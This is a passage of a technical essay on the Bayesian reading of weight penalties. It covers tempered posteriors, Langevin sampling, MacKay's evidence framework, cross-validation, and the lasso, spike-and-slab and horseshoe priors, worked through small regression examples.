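Because of the factor n, a fixed c corresponds to a prior that tightens as the dataset grows. With 500,000 examples instead of 50,000, the same c = 10⁻⁵ gives a prior variance of 0.2. The prior's influence never fades, because its precision grows as fast as the information in the data. If the three-point example had thirty points, a fixed c would still shrink the slope by a fifth, but a fixed prior would shrink it by only 2.4%.

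### Tempering the likelihood or the whole posterior

Authors who change the temperature do so in two ways, and the difference matters for the prior. Let ℓ(w) be the full negative log-likelihood, noise variance included, so that T = 1 is ordinary Bayes. Tempering the likelihood alone gives

exp(−ℓ(w)/T − ‖w‖²/2τ²)

and tempering the whole posterior gives

exp(−[ℓ(w) + ‖w‖²/2τ²]/T) = exp(−ℓ(w)/T − ‖w‖²/2Tτ²)

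In the second form the prior variance is Tτ². Lowering the temperature T gives the data more weight and narrows the prior by the same factor, so the posterior peak stays where it was. In the first form the prior keeps its scale, and the peak moves towards the maximum-likelihood fit as T falls.

For the slope of the line through three points, with σ² = 0.25 and τ² = 0.5, the numbers are:

| | Effective noise variance | Effective prior variance | Slope at the peak | Posterior variance |
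|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes, T = 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood tempered, T = 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.012 |
| Whole posterior tempered, T = 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The last row corresponds to a belief that the labels are very accurate and that slopes are typically about 0.22, yet the resulting slope is four times that size. Fully tempered posteriors at low temperature often have this mismatch. It does not harm the point estimate, but it makes the effective prior hard to defend as a belief about weights.

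With squared error, changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the assumed noise variance, but cross-entropy has no noise variance to change. At T = ½, tempering squares the probability of each class. The squares sum to 0.82 rather than 1 if the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.5 if it gives them equal probabilities. Like the exponentiated hinge loss, the tempered probabilities are therefore not a likelihood for the labels, although they still define a Gibbs posterior. Experiments since 2020 have compared such temperatures on large networks.

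### Sampling by adding noise to gradient descent

For linear regression the Gibbs posterior is a Gaussian that we can write down. For a network, the usual approach is to draw samples from it, and Langevin dynamics does this with a small change to gradient descent. Let U(w) = βL(w) + ½a‖w‖², the negative logarithm of the Gibbs density up to a constant. Each step is

w ← w − η∇U(w) + √(2η) ξ

where η is a small step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction.

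We can see why this samples the right distribution by following many copies of a model with one weight, spread out with density q(w). The gradient term moves copies downhill, producing a flow of −qU′. The noise spreads them from crowded regions to sparse ones, producing a flow of −q′. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel everywhere, which requires q′ = −qU′. The solution is q ∝ exp(−U), the Gibbs posterior.

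In terms of the ordinary learning rate on the data loss, ε = βη, the update becomes

w ← (1 − εaT)w − ε∇L(w) + √(2εT) ξ

This is Hinton's weight decay with λ = aT, plus noise. Both the decay and the noise depend on the temperature T. Reducing the noise without changing the decay tempers the whole posterior, including the prior. To keep the prior fixed, the decay must fall in proportion to T.

For the three-point slope, T = σ² = 0.25, λ = 0.5 and we can take ε = 0.04. Each step shrinks the slope by 2%, adds 0.08 × (1.1 − w) from the data, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. At w = 0.88 the shrinkage and the data term are both 0.0176 and cancel, so the slope fluctuates around 0.88. Its long-run variance v satisfies v = 0.9²v + 0.02, which gives 0.105, compared with 0.1 for the exact posterior. The excess is due to the finite step size, and steps a tenth as long reduce the variance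 to 0.1005.

Sampling takes much longer for networks. Pacelli and colleagues ran the dynamics until they settled, then recorded the weights every 10,000 steps and averaged over 450 records. Baglioni and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and also ran a different sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent is also noisy, because each step uses a random subset of the examples, but this does not make it a Langevin sampler. Leen and Moody (1992) showed that the long-run distribution of such algorithms is generally not a Gibbs distribution in the loss. The noise has to have the same strength everywhere for the argument above to work. If its strength varies with the weight as D(w), the spreading flow becomes −(Dq)′, and the balance gives

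q(w) ∝ (1/D(w)) exp(−∫ U′(w)/D(w) dw)

The weights then move away from regions where the noise is strong, whatever the loss there. If D is constant, the formula reduces to a Gibbs distribution with U divided by D, which is the whole posterior at a different temperature.

### Two limits at zero temperature

As T goes to zero, the influence of the data loss grows. The limit of the posterior depends on whether a or λ stays fixed, since λ = aT.

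As T → 0 with the prior precision a = λ/T fixed, weights with a positive loss L lose probability by a factor exp(−L/T) relative to weights that fit exactly. If exact fits exist, the posterior becomes the prior conditioned on the model's outputs being equal to the labels. The prior therefore still affects the posterior, even though the penalty strength λ goes to zero. If λ is fixed instead, a grows without bound, and the posterior density, proportional to exp(−[L + ½λ‖w‖²]/T), concentrates on the minimum of the penalised loss in brackets.

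In linear regression both limits follow from the ridge formulas with σ² replaced by T. The posterior mean and the variance along singular direction vⱼ are

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y and T/(dⱼ² + λ)

Suppose p is greater than n and the n rows of X are linearly independent, so that exact fits exist. With a fixed, put λ = T/τ² and let T go to zero. The mean tends to

Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

the exact fit with the smallest norm. The prior variance τ² has dropped out of it. Along the n directions in which the inputs vary, the posterior variance goes to zero. In the other p − n directions it equals the prior variance τ² at every temperature. The posterior is thus a Gaussian cloud of exact fits, centred on the shortest one, and τ² sets only its width. With λ fixed, the mean remains the ridge estimate and does not fit the data exactly unless the labels are all zero. The variance goes to zero in every direction, including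 those that the data do not constrain, where it is T/λ.

The smallest example has one training point and two weights. Let the inputs be (1, 2) and the label 5. Every exact fit lies on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and the shortest is (1, 2). Starting from T = 1 and a = 1, we can cool the posterior in both ways:

| | T = 1, a = 1, λ = 1 | T = 0.01, a = 1 | T = 0.01, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior variance | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
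| Mean weights | (0.83, 1.67) | (0.998, 1.996) | (0.83, 1.67) |
| Output for the training point | 4.17 | 4.99 | 4.17 |
| Variance where the data inform | 0.167 | 0.002 | 0.0017 |
| Variance where they do not | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Krogh and Hertz's tiny weight decay is a third case. Taking T to zero with λ fixed, and then λ to zero, also leads to (1, 2), but as a single point with no spread of possible weights.

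That spread affects prediction error. At a new input (2, 1), the mean weights (1, 2) predict 4. When a stays fixed, predictions from individual draws from the zero-temperature posterior vary around 4 with variance 1.8τ². The expected squared error of predicting with one random draw is therefore 1.8τ² larger than that of predicting with the posterior mean, which is the same for every τ². A user who predicts with one draw would do better with a narrower prior, all the way to τ² = 0.

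Papers on the statistical mechanics of networks usually report the second kind of error, averaged over draws. Pacelli and colleagues found the same split for networks with one hidden layer. At zero temperature, the precision of the prior on the last layer does not affect the mean prediction. When that precision is large, the variance falls as one over its square root, whereas in linear regression it falls as one over the precision itself. They therefore predicted that a tighter prior on the last layer would always reduce the test error, and checked this on image data. The error falls because the predictions vary less, so the improvement isn't evidence that the tighter prior describes the weights better.

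For a network, the set of weights that fit the data exactly is generally curved, and the mean weights need not belong to it. Suppose a network has two weights and outputs w₁w₂, and the only label is 1. If a is held fixed, the zero-temperature posterior covers both branches of the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The branches mirror each other, so the mean weights are (0, 0), which give an output of 0, although every draw from the posterior gives 1. The useful prediction is therefore the average of the outputs. If λ is instead held fixed at 0.1, the posterior concentrates at two points, (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95), where the output is 0.9.

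Conditioning on exact outputs also weights the curve unevenly. At a small positive temperature, the posterior fills a thin band around the curve, which is wider where the output changes slowly with the weights. In general, the density along the set of exact fits is the prior density divided by √det(JJᵀ), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the p weights. In linear regression, J = X everywhere, so this factor is constant and has no effect.

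If no weights fit the data exactly, the posterior converges to the weights with the lowest loss when *a* is held fixed in the limit. For a straight line fitted to three points, the single best fit has a slope of 1.1, and the posterior converges to it under any Gaussian prior. If λ is instead held fixed at 0.5, the posterior converges to a slope of 0.88.

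## Estimating the prior scale from the data, from 1992

Once someone has chosen a penalty strength, converting it into a prior variance is simple arithmetic. Lindley and Smith (1972) instead estimated the variance of the weights from the regression data. In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay (1992) set out a general procedure for doing this, which he called the evidence framework, and recommended it to people who train neural networks. He credited the procedure to Steve Gull and John Skilling. Statisticians use the term empirical Bayes for the general approach of estimating a prior's parameters from the data.

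### The marginal likelihood

The denominator of Bayes' rule, p(data), plays no part in finding the weights, but it does depend on the prior variance:

p(data | τ²) = ∫ p(data | w) p(w | τ²) dw

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the average likelihood of the data over weights drawn from the prior. If the prior is too narrow, none of the likely draws fits the data, so the average is low. If it is too wide, a few draws fit well but most fit badly, and the average is low again. MacKay's procedure chooses the prior variance τ² that maximizes this average.

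For the slope of the line through three points, the integral is easy. The least-squares slope is 1.1, and its sampling variance is σ²/Σx² = 0.25/2 = 0.125. If true slopes vary around zero with variance τ², least-squares slopes vary around zero with variance τ² + 0.125. Apart from a constant factor, the marginal likelihood is the density of that Gaussian at 1.1:

| Prior variance τ² | Marginal likelihood | Posterior mean slope |
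|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.192 | 0.88 |
| 1.085 | 0.220 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 1.10 |

The marginal likelihood is highest when τ² + 0.125 equals 1.1², which gives τ² = 1.085 and a penalty strength of 0.23. As τ² increases further, the slope hardly changes, but the marginal likelihood keeps falling. MacKay explains the fall with the Occam factor, which is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. For a weight that the data determine well, the marginal likelihood is roughly the best achievable likelihood times this factor. Making the prior ten times as wide therefore divides the marginal likelihood by about ten, even if the predictions stay the same.

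### The effective number of parameters

With p weights, we can rotate to the directions in which the regression splits into one-weight problems. Let hᵢ be the curvature of the scaled loss L/σ² along direction i, which is dᵢ²/σ² in terms of the singular values. Let M(w) = L(w)/σ² + ½a‖w‖², and let ŵ be the weights that minimise it. The Gaussian integral then gives

log p(data | a) = −M(ŵ) + ½p log a − ½ Σ log(hᵢ + a) + constant

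To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to the prior precision a. Changing a also moves ŵ, but M is flat at its minimum, so this movement has no first-order effect. The derivative is zero when

‖ŵ‖² = p/a − Σ 1/(hᵢ + a)

Multiplying by a turns the right-hand side into a sum of terms 1 − a/(hᵢ + a), and the condition becomes

a = k/‖ŵ‖², with k = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + a)

MacKay calls k the number of good parameter measurements, now usually called the effective number of parameters. Each term in the sum is the ridge shrinkage factor for one direction, which is close to 1 where the data determine the weight and close to 0 where the prior does.

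For curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.1 with a = 1, the terms are 0.990, 0.909 and 0.091, so k is about 1.99. The model has three weights, but the data determine only about two of them. If the least-squares weights are 1.2, −1 and 2, the penalised weights are 1.19, −0.91 and 0.18, with a squared length of 2.27. The update then gives a = 1.99/2.27 = 0.88. Both k and ŵ depend on a, so we refit and repeat until a settles at 0.874.

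The formula is an ordinary variance estimate, 1/a = ‖ŵ‖²/k, with k as the sample size. Dividing by all three weights would count the third weight as evidence that weights tend to be small, when it is small only because the prior shrank it from 2 to 0.18. The same reasoning gives the summed squared error divided by n − k as an estimate of the noise variance.

MacKay also derived the uncertainty of the estimate. The standard deviation of log a is about √(2/k), so the estimate of a is good to within a factor of 2.7 when k = 2 and to within about 10% when k = 200. The three-point slope has k = 0.9, so its prior variance of 1.085 could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

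In a neural network, the curvatures come from the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one peak of the posterior. The update is then no longer exact, because the curvatures change with a.

### Separate scales for groups of weights

The derivation also works when the weights are split into groups, each with its own precision. The update sets a group's precision to its effective number of parameters divided by the squared length of its weight vector. A group might be one layer of a network or all the weights that leave one input. Grouping by input is called automatic relevance determination, because the weights from an input that does not help the fit end up with a very high precision and values near zero.

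The parabola through the three points shows how much the grouping can matter. With one variance for both the slope and the curvature, the marginal likelihood is highest at τ² = 0.68. The slope is then 0.93 and the curvature −0.39, and the prediction at x = 3 is 1.6, although the true line gives 5. With separate variances, the slope is again 1.085. The least-squares curvature is −0.6, and its square, 0.36, is smaller than its sampling variance, 0.375. Noise alone could therefore account for the curvature, and its best prior variance is zero. The parabola becomes a straight line and predicts 4.96. The margin is small, since a least-squares curvature of −0.62 would have given a positive prior variance.

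### A distribution on the scale

Instead of choosing one scale, a modeller can give the scale its own probability distribution and average over it. The usual choice for a variance is the inverse-gamma distribution, with density proportional to (τ²)^(−r−1) exp(−s/τ²), where r and s are positive constants. If each weight has its own variance from this distribution, the prior for the weight is

p(w) ∝ ∫ (τ²)^(−r−3/2) exp(−(s + w²/2)/τ²) dτ² ∝ (1 + w²/2s)^(−(r+½))

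This is Student's t distribution with 2r degrees of freedom. (In wide networks, a similar average over a shared scale leads to Student's t processes.) Its negative logarithm is a logarithmic penalty,

(r + ½) log(1 + w²/2s)

which is nearly quadratic for small weights but grows much more slowly for large ones. With r = 2 and s = 1, the variance averages 1. In the three-point example, this prior moves the posterior peak for the slope from 1.1 to 0.90, whereas a Gaussian with variance 1 moves it to 0.98. If the least-squares slope were 5, the logarithmic penalty would reduce it only to 4.88, and the Gaussian would reduce it to 4.44.

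When all p weights share one variance, the penalty is (r + p/2) log(1 + ‖w‖²/2s). As r and s go to zero, the distribution of τ² becomes flat in log τ² and the penalty becomes (p/2) log‖w‖², which falls without limit as the weights approach zero. *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* (Wolpert, 1993) derived a similar penalty from a flat distribution on a, and pointed out that the exact MAP estimate is then w = 0, whatever the data. Wolpert called this answer silly and blamed the flat distribution. But he added that it was the correct peak under MacKay's assumptions, so the weights from the evidence framework were entirely due to approximation error.

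MacKay answered in *Hyperparameters* that the peak is the wrong thing to compute. His example has four objects whose measured values are 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, with a noise variance of 1. Maximising the marginal likelihood gives a = 0.124. Averaging over the scale and then finding the peak gives nearly the same effective precision, 0.145. MacKay then adds four unmeasured objects. They carry no information, and k does not change because their curvatures are zero. The logarithmic penalty, however, counts all eight weights. The effective precision at the peak rises to 79.2, and the estimates for the first two objects shrink from ±2.8 to ±0.04.

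The true posterior for the measured objects does not change. With many weights, a density can have a very high peak that contains almost no probability, because the peak occupies so little volume. MacKay therefore advised integrating over as many variables as possible. A model has far more weights than scales, so it is better to integrate over the weights and maximise over the scales than the other way round.

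### Whether a tuned prior is still a prior

The evidence framework sets the prior after the data have arrived. MacKay wrote that this bothered him when he first heard the method explained. Wolpert objected formally, arguing that the real prior is the average of the Gaussians over the distribution on their scale, a fixed prior that does not depend on the data. Choosing the scale from the data only approximates this prior, so it still requires subjective assumptions.

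Proponents of the hierarchical reply accept this. The modeller commits to a distribution over scales in advance, and the exact posterior for the weights is an average over all scales, weighted by each scale's probability given the data. If those probabilities have a single sharp peak, using only the best scale gives nearly the same predictions. For linear models, MacKay showed that this changes almost any prediction by only order 1/√k of the prediction's standard deviation, and he judged that k of about 3 is often enough. His correction for uncertainty in the scale raises the posterior variance of the three-point slope from 0.112 to 0.135, though k = 0.9 is too small for the correction to be accurate.

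Empirical Bayesians defend the practice without appealing to a distribution over scales. If the weights are many draws from one population, that population has a real spread, which we can estimate from the data. In *A Flexible Empirical Bayes Approach to Multiple Linear Regression*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimate the prior's shape as well as its spread. Their prior mixes zero-centred Gaussians with a fixed grid of variances, and they estimate the proportions from the data. They show that the approximate posterior mean also solves a penalised regression, with a penalty whose shape comes from the data. In their numerical studies, the method predicted better than standard penalties in many settings and took about as long as cross-validating an L1 penalty.

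Both defences weaken as the data determine more of the prior. MacKay cites an extreme case from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, the "Sure Thing" hypothesis that the data would be exactly what they turned out to be. Its marginal likelihood is enormous, and it can be ruled out only by giving it a tiny prior probability. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) showed a milder case. They used a small neural network as the mean of a Gaussian process and trained it to maximise the marginal likelihood. The model overfitted and made confident but poor predictions outside the range of the training data. There is far less scope for such overfitting when the data determine only a single variance shared by thousands of weights.

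### Comparison with cross-validation

Cross-validation can estimate λ without a prior or a known noise variance. For the line through three points, leaving out each point in turn and predicting it from the other two gives the smallest squared error at λ = 0.22, almost the same as the 0.23 from the marginal likelihood. With so few points, the close agreement is partly luck. An estimate of λ alone also gives no error bars.

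The two methods measure different things. The product rule of probability splits the marginal likelihood into successive predictions:

log p(data) = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The first terms of the marginal likelihood score predictions based on little more than the prior. Cross-validation scores only predictions made after the model has seen most of the data, which is closer to how people use a trained model. Lotfi and colleagues propose a compromise, the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first terms.

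MacKay compared his method with test error, using a model with 60 weights fitted to 37 data points. The marginal likelihood put a at 2.5, with an interval from 1.3 to 5.0. He also measured the error on two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set. The values of a that minimized error on the two sets were further apart than the width of that interval, and he concluded that test error is a noisy guide to choosing a. Wolpert noted that test error in the same graph barely changed over three orders of magnitude in a, which made the comparison an easy test to pass. Both observations can be true, because the minimum of a flat error curve shifts with the noise.

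In a companion study of neural networks, MacKay found that marginal likelihood did not correlate with test error when all weights shared a single prior scale. He took this as a sign of a poor prior and introduced separate scales, which restored the correlation. Wolpert objected that MacKay had used the test set to make this change, and asked why the scales should not be set by cross-validation if performance on held-out data is the standard.

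One practical reason to choose the scales by marginal likelihood is that cross-validation has to retrain the model for every combination of scales it tests, which is feasible for one penalty strength but not for hundreds. The marginal likelihood has a gradient with respect to every scale, so they can all be adjusted together, and no data has to be held out from training.

### Tests on neural networks

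Javid, Handley and colleagues (2020), in *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks*, avoided the Laplace approximation by computing the marginal likelihood with nested sampling, a numerical method that explores the whole posterior. This restricted them to networks with at most 156 parameters. They trained 49 models to predict Boston house prices, each on ten random splits of 506 records into equal halves. Models with higher marginal likelihoods generally had lower test errors. For a given architecture, models that inferred their prior scales did better on both measures than models with every prior variance fixed at 1. But the fixed models also had their noise variance set to 1, the total variance of the standardised prices, while the others inferred it, so some of the improvement may have come from a better noise variance.

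In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) made the Laplace approximation efficient enough to use while training larger networks. Their algorithm alternates between ordinary training of the weights and gradient steps on the scales, with one prior precision per layer. It matched or beat Bayesian predictions with cross-validated settings on six of eight small regression data sets. On one of the other two, which concerns the drag of yachts, its most detailed approximation had an average negative log-likelihood of 5.89, compared with 1.01 for the best cross-validated method.

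On CIFAR-10 images, the method raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 77.4% with cross-validation to 80.5%. Training took about twice as long as a single ordinary run, which is only enough time for cross-validation to try two settings. A residual network's accuracy rose from 83.7% with published settings to 86.1% with the method, but a baseline trained on artificially varied images matched the method's accuracy.

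Immer and colleagues also ranked about 40 architectures per data set by marginal likelihood. The rank correlation with test accuracy was 97% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It was 69% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, where the marginal likelihood was often highest for much smaller networks with slightly lower accuracy.

Lotfi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25 architectures but held the prior precision fixed. At a precision of 100, networks with higher marginal likelihoods were more accurate on CIFAR-100. As the precision fell to 0.1 and then 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, although the accuracies hardly changed. The three-point slope behaves the same way. Once the prior is wide enough, widening it further lowers the marginal likelihood without changing the predictions. The effect is larger in networks with more weights.

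In a smaller experiment, they generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, using smaller coefficients for the higher frequencies. They fitted one model with all nine frequencies and another with only the first three, giving every coefficient a prior variance of 1. The nine-frequency model predicted much better, but its log marginal likelihood was only 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model. Its marginal likelihood caught up only at about 300 points. When its prior variances shrank with frequency, as the true coefficients did, the larger model did well on both measures. The failure therefore came from comparing models under a badly scaled prior, which supports MacKay's view that such failures point to a faulty prior.

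The Laplace approximation also causes part of the trouble with networks, because it accounts for only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate this with a model whose output is the sine of its weight. As the prior widens, it covers more peaks that fit the data equally well, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant while the Laplace estimate keeps falling.

When they tuned the precisions instead of fixing them, the correlation between marginal likelihood and accuracy became positive again, and it was stronger with one precision per layer than with a single precision for the whole network. With a single precision, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks alone. They found no general rule for how many precisions a modeller needs to tune before the marginal likelihood reliably predicts accuracy.

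## Other penalties and the limits of the peak, from 1996

Ridge regression shrinks every weight but almost never makes one exactly zero, so it doesn't tell an analyst with hundreds of inputs which ones to drop. In 1996 the statistician Robert Tibshirani proposed the lasso, which replaces the squared penalty with the sum of the weights' absolute values:

½‖y − Xw‖² + λ Σ|wⱼ|

With noise variance σ², the matching prior has a density proportional to exp(−λ|w|/σ²) for each weight. This is the Laplace distribution with scale σ²/λ, which looks like two exponential distributions back to back. Tibshirani noted that the lasso estimate is the posterior peak under this prior.

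The parabola through the three points shows how the lasso differs from ridge. With λ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25, the Laplace prior has a scale of 0.5 and the same variance as the earlier Gaussian prior, 0.5. Ridge shrank the slope from 1.1 to 0.88 and the curvature from −0.6 to −0.34. The lasso shrinks the slope to 0.85 and the curvature to exactly zero, so the fit is a straight line. It predicts 4.55 at x = 3, where the true line gives 5.

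The lasso sets the curvature to zero because |w| has a corner at w = 0. A squared penalty pulls a weight toward zero with strength λ|w|, which fades as the weight shrinks, but the lasso pulls with strength λ however small the weight is. At zero curvature, the data loss pulls with strength 0.4, less than the lasso's 0.5, so the curvature stays at zero. At zero slope, the data loss pulls with strength 2.2, so the slope moves away from zero.

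### Penalties and their priors

Other penalties combine or modify these two. In the table, each penalty is added to half the summed squared error, and the last column gives the resulting slope and curvature for the three points. All strengths are 0.5, except for the elastic net, which has two strengths of 0.25.

| Penalty | Formula | Matching prior | Slope, curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (ridge) | ½λ × sum of squares | Gaussian, variance σ²/λ | 0.88, −0.34 |
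| L1 (lasso) | λ × sum of absolute values | Laplace, scale σ²/λ | 0.85, 0 |
| Elastic net | λ₁ × sum of absolute values + ½λ₂ × sum of squares | Product of a Laplace and a Gaussian density, rescaled to integrate to one | 0.87, −0.16 |
| Group | λ × length of each group's weight vector | Density falling exponentially with that length | 0.87, −0.33 |
| Logarithmic | λ × sum of log(1 + absolute value/s) | Generalised double Pareto | 0.97, 0 |
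| L0 | λ × number of nonzero weights | Spike and slab, in a limit | 1.10, 0 |

The group penalty treats the slope and the curvature as one group, so it either keeps both or sets both to zero.

The logarithmic penalty addresses a weakness of the lasso, which takes the same amount off a large weight as off a moderate one. In the example, the lasso takes 0.25 off the slope whether least squares gives 1.1 or 11. With s = 1, the logarithmic penalty takes 0.13 off 1.1 and 0.02 off 11. Armagan, Dunson and Lee (2011), in *Generalized Double Pareto Shrinkage*, derive the matching prior by giving each weight its own Gaussian variance. If the variances follow an exponential distribution with a fixed rate, the weights follow a Laplace distribution. If each weight's Laplace distribution also has its own inverse scale, drawn from a gamma distribution, the prior has heavier tails, which make large weights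 more plausible. The prior is proper only if λ is greater than σ².

The L0 penalty has no matching density. The function exp(−penalty/σ²) has the same positive value at every nonzero weight, so its integral is infinite. Polson and Sun (2017), in *Bayesian l0 Regularized Least Squares*, connect it to a prior by writing each weight as an on-off indicator times a value. The indicator is on with probability q, and the value has a wide Gaussian prior. This is the spike-and-slab prior, with a spike of probability at zero and a slab spread over other values. The posterior peak over pairs of indicators and values minimises the L0-penalised loss with

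λ = σ² log((1 − q)/q)

provided that q is below one half and the slab is wide enough for its own penalty on the values to be negligible. In the example, λ = 0.5 corresponds to q = 0.12.

This peak can be a poor guide to the posterior. For the straight line, the slope at the peak is switched on and stays at 1.1. But the posterior probability that the slope is nonzero is only 38% if the slab has a variance of 100, and 6% if the variance is 10,000. A wider slab gives less probability to slopes near 1.1, which is the Occam factor again. The peak hardly moves, because the density of the slab's value counts equally whether the indicator is on or off.

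### Zeros at the peak only

Under the Laplace prior, the posterior density for the curvature has a sharp point at zero, but because it is continuous, it gives zero probability to the curvature being exactly zero. The posterior mean is −0.26, and there is a 27% probability that the curvature is positive. For the slope, which the data determine better, the posterior peak and mean are both 0.85. For either parameter, the posterior mean is zero only if the least-squares estimate is exactly zero, which almost never happens.

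In *The Bayesian Lasso*, Park and Casella (2008) worked with the full posterior instead of its peak. They compared posterior medians with lasso and ridge estimates on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten inputs. A posterior median shrinks a weight but, like the mean, does not select inputs. They also found that the prior's scale should be proportional to the noise's standard deviation when the analyst has to infer both the noise and the weights. Otherwise the joint posterior can have more than one peak, which slows sampling and makes any single estimate harder to interpret.

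Draws from the posterior are not sparse either. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) shows this in a regression where the posteriors under the Laplace prior are centred near the true weights but are wide. To produce sparse draws, a prior must either shrink a weight's distribution fully to zero or push it away from zero.

This makes it doubtful that people who use the lasso believe in its prior. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators*, call inferring such a belief from the penalty a "reverse reading". People choose the lasso because they expect most weights to be negligible, but a long list of independent draws from a Laplace distribution is very unlikely to consist mostly of negligible values. They also cite a result that the lasso can do worse than ridge when there are few measurements and little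 noise, even if the weights come from a Laplace distribution.

Suppose, for example, that we have one noiseless measurement with inputs 1 and 2, so the data give only y = w₁ + 2w₂. As λ goes to zero, the lasso estimate approaches (0, y/2), the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. The ridge estimate approaches (y/5, 2y/5), the shortest exact fit. If the true weights are independent with variance τ², the average squared error is 1.25τ² for the lasso and τ² for ridge. These errors are the same for any weight distribution with that variance, including the Laplace. When the weights are Laplace, the peak under the correct prior therefore has a larger average squared error here than the peak under a Gaussian prior, which is wrong.

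### When most of the weights are zero

The lasso does well when few of the true weights are nonzero, but the rest of its posterior does not. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian Linear Regression with Sparse Priors*, proved this in a simple setting with n weights and one measurement of each, yᵢ = wᵢ + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The lasso moves each measurement towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. The usual λ is about √(2 log n), roughly the largest error that noise alone produces among n measurements. If s of the true weights are nonzero, the lasso's squared error is of order s log n, which is close to the best that any method can guarantee.

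Their theorem assumes that every true weight is zero. As n grows, the Laplace posterior probability within a distance of δ√n/λ from the truth goes to zero, for some constant δ > 0. At the usual λ, nearly all the posterior probability therefore lies at a squared distance of at least order n/log n, which is far more than s log n unless a large share of the weights are nonzero. Lowering λ does not help, because the theorem also covers smaller values.

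For n = 10,000 the usual strength is 4.29, and the expected squared errors, summed over all the weights, are as follows:

| Estimate | All weights zero | Ten weights equal to 10, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.015 | 194 |
| Mean of the Laplace posterior | 94 | 288 |
| One draw from the Laplace posterior | 1,060 | 1,260 |
| Ridge with the best λ | 0 | 909 |

A draw misses each zero weight by only about 0.3, but there are nearly 10,000 of them and the squared errors add up. A narrower prior would reduce this error but also shrink the real effects. To bring the total for the zero weights down to log n, about 9, λ would have to be about 47, and the lasso would then remove any weight much smaller than 47. Castillo and colleagues attribute the failure to using one scale to describe both the zero and the nonzero weights. They conclude that the lasso performs well because of the geometry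 of the peak, not because of the Bayesian interpretation, and they call the full posterior "useless for uncertainty quantification".

The problem comes from the Laplace prior, not from Bayesian inference for sparse weights in general. Castillo and colleagues also study priors that first choose how many weights are nonzero, then which ones, and finally their values. The prior on the number of nonzero weights produces the zeros, so the distribution of the values can be wide. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the posterior then approaches the true weights at the optimal rate. These priors are harder to compute with, and in 2015 the available algorithms could handle hundreds or thousands of inputs, far fewer than the lasso could.

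Some continuous priors also work. The horseshoe prior gives each weight its own Gaussian scale, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. The resulting density is infinite at zero and falls slowly for large weights. According to *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (2021), the horseshoe posterior comes within a distance of order √(s log n) of the truth, the same order as the lasso estimate. Its draws still contain no exact zeros, so selecting inputs requires a threshold. *Nearly optimal Bayesian Shrinkage for High Dimensional Regression* (2017) reports that the Laplace posterior can fail more badly in regression with many inputs. Under certain conditions, the summed absolute error of its draws does not go to zero.

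### Posterior means as penalised fits

So far the penalty has given the prior and the prior has given the peak. But a penalised fit can also be a posterior mean, usually under a different prior. The argument starts with one measurement y = w + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and w has any prior p(w). Averaged over the prior, the density of the measurement is

m(y) = ∫ (2πσ²)^(−1/2) exp(−(y − w)²/2σ²) p(w) dw

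Differentiating the exponential with respect to y brings down a factor of (w − y)/σ². The integral of w times the remaining terms is m(y) times the posterior mean, so

m′(y) = m(y) (E[w | y] − y)/σ²

and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

E[w | y] = y + σ² (log m)′(y)

The posterior mean is the measurement plus a correction towards more common measurements. For the slope of the straight line, the least-squares estimate is 1.1, with a sampling variance of 0.125. Under the Gaussian prior with variance 0.5, least-squares estimates have a total variance of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. The correction is therefore −0.125 × 1.1/0.625 = −0.22, and the posterior mean is 0.88, as before.

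To find the penalty, write ŵ(y) for the posterior mean. Differentiating it shows that its slope in y is the posterior variance divided by σ², which is positive unless the prior allows only one value. Each possible mean w therefore comes from exactly one measurement, y(w). Now choose the penalty φ so that

φ′(w) = y(w) − w

For an actual measurement y₀, the derivative of ½(y₀ − w)² + φ(w) is y(w) − y₀. This is negative when w is below the posterior mean and positive when w is above it, so the posterior mean is the unique minimum. Integrating φ′ with the help of Tweedie's formula gives

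φ(w) = −½(y(w) − w)² − σ² log m(y(w)) + constant

In *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, Gribonval proved this for any prior. With a Gaussian prior, y(w) = w(τ² + σ²)/τ², and φ is the ridge penalty ½(σ²/τ²)w². With other priors, φ is not σ² times the negative log prior.

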